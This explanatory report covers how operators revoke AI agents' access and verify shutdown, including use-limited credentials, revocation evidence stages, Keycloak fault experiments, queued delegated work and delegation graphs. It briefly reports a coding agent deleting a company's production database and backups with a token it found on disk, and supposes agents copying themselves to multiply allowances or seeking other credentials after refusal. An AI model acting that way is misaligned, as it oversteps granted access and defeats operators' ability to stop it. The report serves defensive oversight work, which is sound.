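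When systems share faults, the operator is more likely to close all of them, but a failure leaves more of them open. In the extreme case, where all 50 systems succeed or fail together, she closes everything 99% of the time and nothing the other 1%. She still leaves an average of half a system open per emergency, the same as with independent systems. However the failures are related, the chance of closing everything can't fall below 50%, because the chance that at least one system fails is at most 50 times 1%.

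### Comparing tokens with processor caches

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares revocation with a problem in processor design. Parakhin works at Okta.

A processor with several cores keeps copies of data in a small, fast memory beside each core, called a cache. When one core changes a value, the copies in the other caches are out of date. A set of rules called a coherence protocol stops the cores from using these old copies. Parakhin compares a token to a cached copy of a permission. Revoking the permission changes the original, and an agent that uses a revoked token is like a core reading an old value.

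The comparison is fairly detailed. MESI, a standard coherence protocol, takes its name from the four states of a cached copy, and Parakhin matches each one to a state of an agent's access:

- **Modified:** the agent can delegate its access to others.
- **Exclusive:** the agent is the only holder of a credential.
- **Shared:** several agents have the same access.
- **Invalid:** the issuer has revoked the access.

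Parakhin adds states for the period when the issuer has sent a revocation but has not yet received an acknowledgement. Unauthorised operations build up during this period, so an analysis that treats revocation as instant will underestimate them.

Processor cores are built to follow the protocol, but an agent's software might not follow it, and someone can copy the agent's token to another machine. Parakhin accepts that the two systems enforce their rules differently and claims only an "operational equivalence", checked by listing the possible changes of state.

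#### Four ways to revoke access

Parakhin simulated four strategies. In the main scenario, one agent updates sales records at 100 operations per tick, the simulator's unit of time, and the issuer revokes the agent's access at the start.

| Strategy | What happens | Limit on unauthorised operations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | The issuer notifies every holder and waits for acknowledgements | Speed × network delay | 500 |
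| Lease | The credential works until it expires | Speed × lifetime | 6,000 |
| Lazy | The holder checks with the issuer at intervals | Speed × (network delay + interval between checks) | 2,400 |
| Use limit | The credential works for *n* operations, then needs renewal | *n* | 50 |

The network delay was 5 ticks, the lease 60 ticks, the interval between checks 23 ticks and the use limit 50 operations. All ten runs gave identical results because nothing in this scenario was random.

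The lazy result doesn't match the stated settings. Parakhin calculates it as 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400, using a network delay of one tick, but the listed delay is five ticks, which would give 2,800. The discrepancy doesn't change the ranking, but it undermines the paper's description of the match as exact.

The lease allowed 120 times as many unauthorised operations as the use limit, a ratio that follows directly from the chosen settings. A use limit of 6,000 operations would have done no better than the lease. The simulation shows what the formulas imply for a very fast agent, but not how quickly any real service cuts one off.

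In the other two scenarios, the use limit was not the best strategy. One involved ten much slower agents in a payment system, with authority passed down through three levels. Eager revocation allowed an average of 14.9 unauthorised operations, the lease 29.9, the use limit 32.3 and lazy checking 35.3. Slow agents can do little in a few ticks, so a limit of 60 operations per credential offered no advantage.

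In the remaining scenario, agents suddenly sped up to 12 operations per tick, and a falling trust score triggered revocation automatically. Lazy checking allowed 10.8 operations, the use limit 16.0, eager revocation 108.0 and the lease 2,950.8. Parakhin explains that eager revocation did badly because agents kept working while the issuer waited for acknowledgements. The comparison with the lease is rather unfair, since the lease lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300.

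Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten operations a second should not hold credentials limited only by time. The scenarios don't test that threshold because they measure time in ticks, which have no fixed length in seconds. The reasoning still holds, because doubling an agent's speed doubles what it can do before a token expires.

### Limiting a credential by number of uses

South had already proposed credentials with a fixed number of uses, on the grounds that nobody can guarantee timely revocation across every system. Parakhin's proof that this caps the damage is short:

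1. The issuer gives the agent a credential that works for *n* calls.
2. The agent has made *k* of those calls when the operator revokes its access.
3. It can make at most *n* − *k* more calls with that credential.
4. It then has to ask for a new credential, and the issuer refuses.

Suppose the limit is 50 calls and the agent has made 20. It can make only 30 more, however fast it works. That takes 15 seconds at two calls a second and 0.3 seconds at 100 calls a second.

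A rate limit slows an agent down but leaves its credential working, so the amount the agent can do keeps growing until someone revokes the credential.

A use limit alone can be worse than a short expiry time for a slow agent. An agent that makes one call an hour could keep a 50-use credential for two days, so it makes sense to set both limits. The agent can then make only as many calls as the use limit allows or as it can fit in before the credential expires, whichever is smaller. Parakhin cites James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which harm gets through when several defences have the same weakness. The two limits work well together because their weaknesses differ, since a time limit is weak against fast agents rather than slow ones.

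Agents must renew their credentials more often when each one allows fewer operations. Parakhin estimates that renewal adds an overhead of 2% with a limit of 50 operations and 10% with a limit of 10, assuming each renewal takes as long as one operation. If the issuer goes offline, healthy agents also stop once they have used up their credentials.

The cap also depends on someone ordering the revocation. Until then, the issuer keeps renewing the credential, so an agent limited to 50 uses per credential can delete 5,000 records after 99 renewals.

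### Who keeps the count

In Parakhin's published algorithm, each agent tracks its own remaining operations and requests renewal when the count reaches zero. This works in a simulation where every agent follows the rules, but an emergency stop can't depend on the agent's cooperation. Faulty software could ignore the counter. If someone copied a 50-use credential to a second machine with its own counter, the two machines could make 100 calls in total.

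*Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, by Bowers, Bauer and colleagues, addressed how to limit the number of times a credential can be used, well before language-model agents. Signed credentials are easy to copy, so in their design each one names an online server, a "ratifier", that must approve every use and keep count. Detecting overuse later may be enough in some payment systems, but not for access control, because by then the agent has already made the call.

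The design also tries not to waste an agent's permitted uses. If a task needs two permissions and the agent has only one, the attempt should not use up that one. Otherwise, a healthy agent could lose access through failed attempts.

Companies can already buy software that counts each use of a token on the server. HashiCorp's Vault stores passwords and keys and gives them to programs that present a token. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Tokens*, an administrator creates a token that lasts one hour and can be used twice. Looking up the token's details counts as one use and writing a value counts as the other, so Vault refuses the next request. An operator therefore has to know what counts as a use, since harmless lookups can exhaust a small limit.

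Vault's limit applies to requests to Vault itself. If an agent makes one request and receives an ordinary database password, Vault doesn't count what the agent then does in the database.

Zhou and Zhang explain that checking how many uses remain and reserving one must be a single indivisible step. Otherwise, if two calls arrive together when only one use is left, the server could allow both.

A use limit is much less necessary when a central server keeps the count, because a server that approves every call can also check whether the operator has revoked the agent and refuse its next call. The limit is then mainly a backup in case the revocation order gets lost.

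A use limit is more useful when each connected system, rather than the agent, counts the calls it receives and contacts the issuer only once every *n* calls. But if ten systems accept copies of the same credential and each counts to 50, the agent can make 500 calls in total.

### Many credentials and many copies

Parakhin's limit applies to each permission separately. If all seven of the shop agent's credentials allowed 50 calls each, it could make up to 350 calls after the operator's order. With 50 systems and a separate credential for each, the total could reach 2,500. But the shop agent's refund key and database password have no use limit, so there is no cap on its total calls until someone cancels both.

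Agents that create other agents can also multiply a limit. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the purchase to two other agents. Each stays within its own limit of one item, but together they buy two.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines the same problem in agents that can change and copy their own software. If an agent allowed to spend 100 units makes two modified copies of itself and each inherits the full allowance, the copies can spend 200 units in total. Restoring an earlier version of an agent can also bring back an allowance that the agent has already spent or that someone has revoked.

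The researchers' solution is a ledger that the agents can't change. When an agent splits in two, the ledger divides its remaining allowance between the copies and shuts off the original in the same step. A restored version counts as a new agent and doesn't get its old allowance back. Their prototype made the intended decision in all 32 test cases. The ledger covers only actions that go through it, so an agent with a separate API key could still act outside it.

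### When one call is enough

The number of calls an agent makes doesn't measure the harm it does, because looking up 4,800 product descriptions may do no damage, while a single call of another kind can wreck a business.

Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies, said that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups in one API call, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours.

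Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, the company's cloud provider, explained that the agent had found a long-lived token on disk and used it to call an older part of Railway's API. Railway later recovered the database.

A use limit would not have prevented the deletion, because even a credential good for only one call would have allowed it. Faster revocation would probably not have helped either, since nobody had time to notice the problem and order the revocation.

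Parakhin acknowledges that a use limit caps the number of operations but not their effect. An agent trying to cause harm could use its remaining calls for the most damaging operations. Revocation also doesn't erase what an agent has already read, so an agent that has copied 50 customer records into its working context still has them after its access ends.

When a call can do serious damage, it is safer to limit its effect. Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted data immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API, so an agent with a valid token can still order a deletion, but the operator has time to cancel it.

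## Checking that every system has cut the agent off

When an operator logs an agent out, her console will probably show success within seconds. But this often means only that another system has received the logout request, so the agent may still be able to issue refunds.

### How a logout can succeed and leave access open

With push delivery, the receiving system acknowledges an event such as `session-revoked` before it ends any sessions. Backman, Jones and colleagues, in *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, recommend this order so that the sender doesn't have to wait for the receiver to finish. The sender's log can therefore show a successful delivery while the agent is still logged in.

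A sender may not resend an event once the receiver has acknowledged it. If the receiver then crashes before closing the agent's session, nothing prompts a retry, and the sender's records show a normal delivery.

In the identity provider Keycloak, a receiver can request events about a particular user. According to Keycloak's *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)*, Keycloak sends the normal success reply even if no such user exists, so that nobody can use the request to find out who has an account. A receiver that sent a misspelled agent name would therefore get a success reply but no events about the agent.

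A success message can also be wrong. Google's console tells customers that a deleted API key can no longer be used. In a test for the security company Aikido, Leon (2026, *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*) deleted keys and then sent three to five requests a second with them. In ten trials, the keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Google first declined to fix the delay, but on 22 May it reopened the report as a top-priority bug, so the delay may be shorter now.

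### Six stages of a revocation

Liu, Yu and Zhang, whose blocked-receiver experiment was mentioned earlier, divide a revocation into six stages. The last column lists places where an operator could look for evidence of each stage.

| Stage | What has happened | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The identity provider's log |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed event in its queue | The sender's queue |
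| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the event | The sender's delivery log |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the event | The receiver's own records |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored an order to refuse the agent and returned a receipt | The receipts |
| C5 | No call through any of those gateways has taken effect during a set period after the revocation | The files, databases and other systems the agent could change |

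Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only if the issuer has recorded it (C0) and every gateway has reached both C4 and C5. They treat C1 to C3 as signs of progress.

An operator needs the evidence from both C4 and C5. An agent that produces no effects may be idle but still have access, and receipts may not reveal a call that a gateway let through before it stored the order, or because of a bug.

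The researchers acknowledge that the verdict covers only a fixed list of gateways, a fixed set of calls and a fixed period. The agent might still get through a gateway that nobody listed, or make a successful call the next day.

### Why a stored event can't settle the question

Liu and colleagues prove that no rule can reliably decide whether a revocation is complete if its evidence ends at the receiver's stored event (C3). The proof compares two possible cases:

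1. In one case, the receiver stores the event and passes it to every gateway. The gateways refuse all the agent's calls.
2. In the other, the receiver stores the same event, but one gateway never gets it. That gateway lets through a call that deletes a record.
3. The evidence from C0 to C3 is identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only this evidence must give the same answer for both.
4. If the answer is "complete", it is wrong about the case with the deleted record. If the answer is anything else, the rule fails to recognise the revocation that worked.

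Collecting more evidence about delivery doesn't help, because the two cases differ only in what happens afterwards.

The proof allows an exception when the operator has a stronger guarantee about the gateways. If every gateway refuses all calls after 30 seconds without contact from its receiver, each one will either get the event or start refusing calls. The operator could then reasonably treat a stored event as enough after a short wait. However, a network fault would also stop every healthy agent behind those gateways.

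### The Keycloak experiment

In the experiment with the blocked receiver, Liu and colleagues tested whether this gap appears in running software. They used 16 hosts in Amazon's cloud. Eight ran the gateways, and the other eight ran Keycloak, its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, the program that sent the calls and a controller that created the fault.

The 225 calls were based on file and database changes that an agent had attempted in MCPMark, a public set of tasks for testing agents. Each call that got through created one real file or database row. The researchers counted the files and rows directly in the connected services, so a gateway that wrongly reported a refusal couldn't have affected the totals.

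They ran 30 blocks of tests, each with three phases:

- In the **normal** phase, everything worked.
- In the **fault** phase, the researchers blocked one receiver from contacting its four gateways.
- In the **recovery** phase, they removed the block and waited for the missing receipts.

In every phase, they created a real Keycloak session, logged it out, waited for the gateways to reach the expected state, and then sent all 225 calls. They alternated the order of the normal and fault phases, and recovery always followed the fault.

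| Phase | Calls sent | Calls allowed | Files and rows created | Did the affected receiver store the event? | Receipts from its gateways, per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6,750 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Fault | 6,750 | 3,360 | 3,360 | Yes | 0 of 4 |
| Recovery | 6,750 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 4 of 4 |

In the normal phase, a single logout at Keycloak closed all eight gateways in all 30 blocks. So when every path completes, an operator can cut an agent off from several systems with one action, at least if the agent has no credentials that bypass the gateways.

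In the fault phase, Keycloak's delivery records would have looked the same as in the normal phase. The only differences between the phases were the missing receipts and the 3,360 files and rows.

The recovery phase helps rule out a permanent defect in the gateways or a broken test program as the cause of the failures.

#### Limits of the experiment

In the fault phase, 49.78% of calls got through. That share results from the layout of the experiment and doesn't measure how often such failures happen in practice. With only one gateway cut off, it would have been about 12%.

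The researchers also wrote the adapter that links a Keycloak session to the agent's permission at each gateway. A company would need its own version, and a mistake in it could leave the agent with access even if every message arrived. Keycloak's event feature is also experimental, and its documentation warns against using it in production.

In smaller tests, the researchers replaced parts of the setup. With a different policy engine, the component that decides whether to allow a call, they got the same result, 112 of 225 calls, so the gap wasn't specific to their own gateway code.

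Polling worked when tested, but a receiver couldn't use it to recover a pushed event it had already acknowledged, because Keycloak no longer held that event for delivery. A second delivery route therefore wouldn't fix a failure that happens after the acknowledgement.

### The test with a live agent

Replayed calls don't show how an agent reacts when it loses access. For their live-agent test, Liu and colleagues used MCPMark's own agent with gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. They compared 20 runs with working gateways to 20 with the fault. After the agent's first tool call finished, but before the agent received the result, they logged out the session in Keycloak and waited for both receivers to confirm the event.

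When the gateways worked, the 31 refused calls came from 17 of the 20 runs. In the other three runs, the agent stopped after its first call and never tested the revocation, so the researchers recorded them as providing no evidence.

With the fault, the 344 allowed calls came from 18 runs, and the 145 changes to files or data came from 16 of those.

The agent made fewer calls when the gateways refused it, which is encouraging because it could have kept trying. But the test used one small model, which passed the benchmark's checks in only 4 of 60 runs, including a third set of runs with no revocation. A more capable agent might respond to a refusal by looking for another credential.

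### Simpler rules and the cost of repair

An operator might want to skip some of this evidence. Liu and colleagues compared three rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation.

| Rule for declaring the revocation complete | Cases declared complete | Wrong declarations |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver has stored the event | 8 | 7 |
| Every gateway has returned a receipt | 6 | 5 |
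| All the required evidence, including the check for effects | 1 | 0 |

The rule based on receipts failed in three cases where calls had taken effect, one where evidence about effects was missing and one where the observation period hadn't ended. The full rule's perfect score is limited evidence of its accuracy, because the correct answers came from the same six-stage definition as the rule. The comparison is more useful as a list of situations that simpler rules miss.

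The researchers also simulated ways to repair missed deliveries across 1,000 gateways. The most thorough method pushed each event directly to the gateways and also let them get it from one another or from a shared log. When the simulation blocked a fifth of direct deliveries, each gateway allowed an average of 0.9 calls after revocation, compared with 50.5 when gateways only checked a log at intervals.

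When the simulation blocked half the deliveries, the thorough method still allowed only 1.7 calls per gateway, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway. The researchers reported this as a failure because they had set a limit of 8.1 in advance. One or two extra messages per gateway seem acceptable for an emergency stop, and many companies could reasonably set a higher limit. But the simulation used simplified models of each method, so real systems could need a different number of messages.

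### Step 1: Fix the list of systems

The stages suggest a procedure that an operator can follow without special software. Before she sends the logout, she completes her list of the agent's credentials and the systems that accept them. If she builds the list from the replies instead, it will omit any system that never replies. She can add a system she discovers later, but shouldn't remove one because it is slow to reply.

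An incomplete list can leave attackers with access, as happened at Aqua Security, which maintains the open-source security scanner Trivy. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers stole a privileged access token in late February. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March, but the replacement was "not fully comprehensive", and the attackers kept access through credentials that were still valid.

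On 19 March the attackers used this access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The team contained that attack in about three hours, but on 22 March it found that the attackers had got back in. If the team had tested the credentials it had replaced, it would probably have found nothing wrong, because the attackers were using others.

### Step 2: Collect a receipt from each system

A useful receipt lists the system, the revoked credential and the time the system began refusing it. A 200 or 202 reply to the logout message isn't enough. Some products show the end of a session on an administration page or in a log, which an operator can use instead. If a product provides none of these, she should leave the entry blank and rely on the next two steps.

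If she uses Keycloak to send events, she should also check for failed deliveries. By default, Keycloak tries eight times to push an event, then sets it aside for 30 days for an administrator to inspect. An event that has been set aside is a clear sign that a receiver never acknowledged the order.

### Step 3: Try a harmless call with the revoked credential

Y-Security's *Testing for Logout Functionality* (2026) describes a test in which the tester logs out of the single sign-on system and then tries to open a protected page in the application. The application should ask for a new login. The guide also advises checking whether a copied cookie or token works on another device.

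The operator's test call should read something unimportant, such as the title of a public help-desk article. The agent's credential must have allowed that call before the revocation, because otherwise a refusal might only mean that the agent never had permission to make it.

A general outage could also cause a refusal, so she needs a control, which is the same call made with a different credential that should still work. In *Optional Traps*, the legitimate program served as the control. Its requests still succeeded after the revocation, so a broken gateway couldn't explain why the attacker's requests were refused.

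One refused call may not be enough when a service runs on many servers. One minute after Leon deleted a Google key, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial but only 5% in another. At 5%, a single test call has a 95% chance of a refusal even though the key still works. If each call had an independent 5% chance of success, the operator would need 59 calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one succeed:

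**1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95**

At four calls a second, this takes about 15 seconds. But calls from one place may keep reaching the same servers, so it helps to test from several. In another of Leon's trials, 82% of requests from a machine in the eastern United States succeeded in the first minute, and 32% from one in Southeast Asia.

The operator should also try to obtain new tokens, because a revoked token may fail a test call even though the user can still get another. Broadcom's support article *OIDC token revocation design (full logout)* describes a customer who revoked an access token and found that replaying an earlier request still produced a new one. For the shop's calendar, the operator would therefore test the access token, the refresh token and a fresh login through the employee's browser.

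Sometimes she can't make these calls because a vendor holds the credential or it exists only in the agent's memory. If a vendor holds it, she can ask the vendor to run the test. Testing a similar credential gives weaker evidence, because revoking one token doesn't necessarily revoke another.

### Step 4: Look for later effects

The operator should then check what changed after the revocation, using records from the systems the agent could change, such as the payment service's list of refunds. The identity provider's log records logins and tokens, but usually not how a token was later used.

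She should watch for at least as long as any remaining credential or stored approval could keep working. Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes for the deletion of a Google API key to take effect, which leaves a margin over the longest delay in the tests. If the shop's agent had a 12-hour cloud role that nobody had blocked, she would have to watch until the role expired.

Clock differences can cause errors too. If the order service's clock is two minutes slow, it will record a 9:06 change at 9:04, which makes the change seem to come before a 9:05 revocation. Liu and colleagues kept their hosts' clocks within 10 milliseconds of one another, but an operator comparing logs from outside vendors can't expect their clocks to agree that closely. She can check by hand any entries from the last few minutes before the revocation.

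Logs don't always show which credential was used for a request. Leon found that Google grouped requests made with any deleted key under the label "UNKNOWN", so a refused request in that group could have come from the agent or from a forgotten program with an old key. When an employee and her agent share an account, the operator may have to ask the employee which changes were hers.

If the agent changed something after the revocation, that finding should stay on the record even if a later receipt shows that the system has closed access, because closing access doesn't undo a change such as a deletion. The software that Liu and colleagues built to apply their test works this way.

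### Step 5: Record unknowns as unknown

Some systems will provide no receipt, no usable log or no way to test the credential. An hour without trouble doesn't show that they have cut the agent off, because the agent might not have used them in that time. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, keep a separate "indeterminate" verdict for missing evidence and never change it to success because of a timeout.

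The following record is illustrative. It assumes that the operator began cutting off the shop's agent at 9:05 and completed the record at 9:40.

| System | Receipt | Test calls | Changes by the agent after 9:05 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk | Administration page shows session ended at 9:05 | Old cookie refused | None | Closed |
| Calendar | Refusal confirmed at 9:06 | Access token, refresh token and new login refused | None | Closed |
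| Search tool | None | Succeeded | None | Open |
| Order service | Refusal confirmed at 9:31 | Refused | Two orders changed at 9:12 | Closed late; orders need review |
| Cloud files | Blocking policy applied at 9:08 | Refused | Log not yet available | Unknown |
| Payment service | Key deleted at 9:10 | 60 calls refused | None | Closed |
| Stock database | Password changed at 9:09 | New login refused | None so far, but nobody has checked for an open connection | Unknown |

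The search tool has no suspicious entries in its log, but the test call succeeded, so the agent can still use it. The stock database refused the login, but a connection the agent opened before 9:09 could still be working. The operator should treat both unknown systems as open until she has the missing evidence, and start with the database, where the agent could do more damage.

She can practise the whole procedure beforehand with a harmless agent, ideally while blocking one system from receiving the revocation. If the completed record still marks that system as closed, she has found a fault in her checks before an emergency.

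## Stopping delegated and queued work

Even after the operator's record shows all seven of the shop agent's credentials as closed, work the agent started earlier may still go ahead, because other programs are now carrying it out with their own credentials. The table lists the usual kinds of leftover work.

| What remains | Why it continues | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A sub-agent with its own credential | An issuer gave it a separate credential | Revoking that credential |
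| A message in a queue | A worker program will collect it and act under its own identity | Deleting the message, or making the worker refuse it |
| A scheduled job | The scheduler starts it, whether or not the agent still exists | Disabling the schedule and stopping any run in progress |
| A webhook, which makes one system call another when something happens | The two systems no longer need the agent | Deleting the webhook |
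| A reservation | The provider holds the item until someone confirms it or the hold expires | Releasing the hold, or blocking its confirmation |
| An operation a service has accepted | The service needs no further permission to finish it | Cancellation by that service, if it is still possible |

### A queued message that outlives the agent

In their September 2026 paper on long-running agents, Zhu and Wang describe a shutdown that appears to succeed:

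1. An agent puts a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider.
2. The controller, the program shutting the agent down, cancels the task and receives a success reply.
3. It revokes the token that started the task.
4. It confirms that the agent's process has exited.
5. A remote worker collects the message and turns the reservation into a completed transaction.

All three signs of success were accurate: the task's server had accepted the cancellation, the token no longer worked, and the process had ended. But the message had entered the queue before any of this happened, and the worker needed neither the token nor the process to handle it.

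If the shop's agent had queued 200 refunds by 9:05, a payment worker with its own key could keep issuing them after the operator deleted the agent's key, even though all her test calls with the deleted key would fail.

The effect of a cancellation depends on how far the task has progressed. A controller can often discard a task that has not yet been accepted. Once a task is accepted, it may already have messages in a queue, and once it is running, it may have passed credentials to other agents. A task that is nearly finished may complete before the cancellation arrives. Zhu and Wang also cite experiments on agent frameworks in which work continued after a cancellation or timeout, or ran a second time.

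### Why cancellation is only a request

MCP lets a tool server turn a long call into a task, which the agent's software can check on later or ask to cancel. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a server that receives a valid cancellation request must acknowledge it but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still be listed as "working" afterwards and may end as "completed".

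The agent's software may also delete its stored data about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation request. This is reasonable when a user has lost interest in the result, but an operator needs the task's identifier to find out what happened. She should save the identifier before cancelling and keep checking the task's status. The server may delete its record once the task's stated lifetime has passed, so she shouldn't wait until the next day to check.

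According to Model Context Protocol documentation, a server should stop work on an ordinary call when it is cancelled, but may ignore the cancellation if it can't stop the call or has already finished it. The agent's software should ignore any response that arrives after the cancellation, so it could discard the only message showing that a refund went through.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to give one another tasks, has a similar limit. The *cancelTask method* page on pub.dev, which documents a software library for A2A, warns that a request to cancel a task may fail because the task has already finished or doesn't support cancellation. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also lets agents work together without revealing their plans or tools, so an operator may be unable to see whether a remote agent has passed the task to a third agent.

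Neither protocol guarantees that a request to stop work will succeed, because a server may not be able to comply. For example, it may not be able to stop a payment that its bank has already accepted.

### Retiring the authority and blocking its effects

Zhu and Wang propose a method that covers both new work and work already under way. It starts from the root, their term for the grant that gave the agent its authority. In the shop's case, the root could be the employee's permission for the agent to handle customer requests.

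The operator retires the grant with a single entry in a permanent ledger. After that, nobody can use the grant to issue new credentials or delegate more work. The entry also fixes the lists of systems to check and of messages that the agent or its delegates have sent under the grant.

Each system that can carry out a consequential action then starts refusing actions that came from the retired grant. It has to check for this at the last point where it can still stop the action. For queued refunds, the payment service must check which grant each refund came from, because the worker's own key is still valid.

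The barriers can't all take effect at the moment of the cut. Suppose the operator makes the cut at 9:05:00 and the payment service installs its barrier at 9:05:08. The service may still accept a refund at 9:05:03, but it must later issue a receipt showing that it accepted the refund before the barrier. It must refuse a refund that arrives at 9:05:10. Each service uses the order of events in its own log, so the method works even if different companies' clocks disagree.

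Checking each system separately can miss a message that is moving between two of them. The help desk might correctly report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and the courier might correctly report an empty inbox just before that message arrives.

To prevent this, every message has a unique identifier and must reach exactly one recorded end. The receiving system accepts it as a known piece of work, a barrier rejects it, or it expires under an enforced deadline. The method then requires three lists to match:

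**messages fixed at the cut = messages recorded as sent = messages with a recorded end**

The lists must contain the same identifiers. Matching totals wouldn't be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate could cancel each other out.

**The verdict.** A separate program examines the evidence and returns one of three results, which Zhu and Wang call "quiescent", "not quiescent" and "indeterminate":

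- **Stopped** means that every barrier is in place and the evidence accounts for all the old work and messages.
- **Not stopped** means that the evidence identifies something still active, such as an open task or an undelivered message.
- **Cannot tell** means that evidence is missing or contradictory, and nothing is known to be active.

A known problem takes priority over missing evidence. If the courier doesn't respond but the payment service reports an open refund task, the verdict is "not stopped".

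The six-stage test described earlier checks whether gateways refuse an agent's new calls. This method also covers actions that a service accepted before the gateways began refusing calls.

### Tests of the method

Zhu and Wang built a working version and ran 17 test cases. Seven tested what happened to an action a worker had already scheduled. In each, the worker acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway.

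| What the controller did | Cases | Result of the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Also retired the grant, but installed no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Also retired the grant and installed a barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
| Did the same, then reloaded the ledger from disk | 1 | Refused |
| Did the same while a second process held an outdated copy of the ledger | 1 | Refused |

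The worker had scheduled the action before the controller intervened, so the comparison isolates the effect of the barrier. Retiring the grant wasn't enough to stop the late action.

The other ten cases covered situations such as missing evidence, messages in transit and repeated requests. All 17 cases had the expected outcome, but in three of them the expected outcome was that the late action would get through.

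The researchers also tested the program that checks the evidence. They altered records of the test runs in 44 ways, for example by moving a message's sending time to after the cut, and recalculated the digital fingerprints to hide the tampering. The program rejected all 44 altered records, so it checks the order and meaning of events as well as the fingerprints.

All the tests ran locally, and the actions were harmless entries in a file. The tests used no real payment service, queue provider or MCP server. The checker shared no code with the main program, but the same researchers wrote both and decided the correct answers. The results are good evidence that the software follows its design, but they provide little evidence of how often the method would work across several companies.

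### Systems that offer no evidence

Zhu and Wang prove that the method never wrongly returns "stopped" if the list of systems is complete, every consequential action passes through a system with a barrier, and each piece of work has a record of the grant it depends on. The systems must also report honestly, because a provider that invents its records could make the verdict wrong.

Some systems can't provide evidence that delegated work has stopped. Suppose the courier's agent can't list its open tasks, block the old grant or confirm that a task has ended, and its tasks have no enforced expiry time. The shop would receive the same information whether the agent had dropped its request or was going to send a van tomorrow. No checker could reliably distinguish the two cases, so the only safe verdict is "cannot tell", however long the operator waits.

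This result could be common today because an acknowledgement under MCP or A2A doesn't supply the evidence the method needs. Each provider would have to offer more than the protocols require, and a single unresponsive provider prevents a "stopped" verdict for the whole shutdown.

The operator can still use the verdict to see where to intervene. She could phone the courier or ask the warehouse to refuse the van.

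### When several people rely on the same agent

An operator might try to avoid these gaps by revoking everything downstream of the agent. This can stop work that someone else authorised.

Suppose the shop's support agent and its warehouse agent both delegate work to a shipping agent, which delegates to the courier's booking agent. The operator withdraws the support agent's delegation. If she also stops everything downstream, the warehouse agent can no longer send parcels, although nothing is wrong with its own delegation.

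Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for deciding which agents should lose their authority. They treat delegations as arrows on a map that starts from trusted sources, such as the shop's owner. An agent has authority if it can be reached from a trusted source along at least one path of valid delegations. When someone withdraws a delegation *e* from a map *G*, the agents that lose authority are:

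**T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})**

Here reach(*G*) is the set of reachable agents, and the backslash means "except for". An agent loses its authority only if every path to it uses the withdrawn delegation. The shipping agent and the courier's agent both keep working because the shipping agent can still be reached through the warehouse agent.

The shipping agent and the courier's agent should both lose their authority when the warehouse's delegation ends. Revoking access only in the shop's own records would stop the shipping agent but miss the courier's agent, which belongs to another company.

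Applying the rule can also go wrong in an emergency, when an operator withdraws several delegations at once. Suppose she suspects the support agent and the warehouse agent, and withdraws both their delegations to the shipping agent. If her software checks each withdrawal separately, it finds a valid path through the other agent each time and stops no agents. It has to remove both delegations from the map before working out which agents can still be reached.

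The researchers tested 39,991 sets of withdrawals on random maps, withdrawing two to four delegations at a time. Combining the separate answers missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. It missed 0.24 agents on average and five at most.

They also tested the rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. In 13 of these, an agent had more than one source of authority. In all 320 cases where authority was withdrawn but a shared agent had another valid path, VERA kept the agent working, while revoking everything downstream stopped it. Revocation that relied on one company's records missed agents in all 880 cases where it should have extended to another company.

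These totals overstate the amount of evidence, because the researchers ran each combination 20 times and got the same result each time. The workflows were also designed for the test. The rule's perfect score follows from its definition, so the more informative results are how often agents were shared and how the simpler methods failed.

For 2,000 agents, the calculation took about two milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took just under half a second. A system does this when a revocation arrives rather than on every call.

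VERA doesn't deliver revocation notices, so they can still fail in the ways described earlier. It also treats one valid source of authority as enough. A task that needs approval from both the support team and the warehouse should stop if either approval is lost, which requires a different rule.

An operator should disable a shared agent completely, rather than follow VERA's rule, when the agent itself is the problem. If the shipping agent is sending parcels to the wrong addresses, she should shut it down even if it has another valid delegation, and accept the disruption.

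#### Separating one person's work from another's

A shared agent that should keep running may still have work from a source the operator has cut off. For example, the shipping agent might be authorised through the warehouse while an order from support waits in its queue. VERA determines whether the agent keeps its authority but doesn't deal with that order.

Zhu and Wang's system records which grant each piece of work depends on. The support order can continue only if the system moves it in a single step to another valid grant, such as the warehouse's. That grant must be enough to authorise the order, and the move can't change the remaining work or widen its effects. Without these conditions, the agent could continue the support agent's work just because it also has permission to work for the warehouse. If the order needed both grants, losing either one would stop it.

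### Revocation along a chain of delegations

The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper, edited by South, explains why chains of agents make revocation hard. Some token formats, including Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent create a more restricted copy of its token for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. The sub-agent can then do the same for another agent. This makes delegation fast and limits what each agent can do, but the issuer may not know that the later tokens exist. If a user revokes the first agent's access, there is no clear way to pass the revocation immediately to the rest of the chain.

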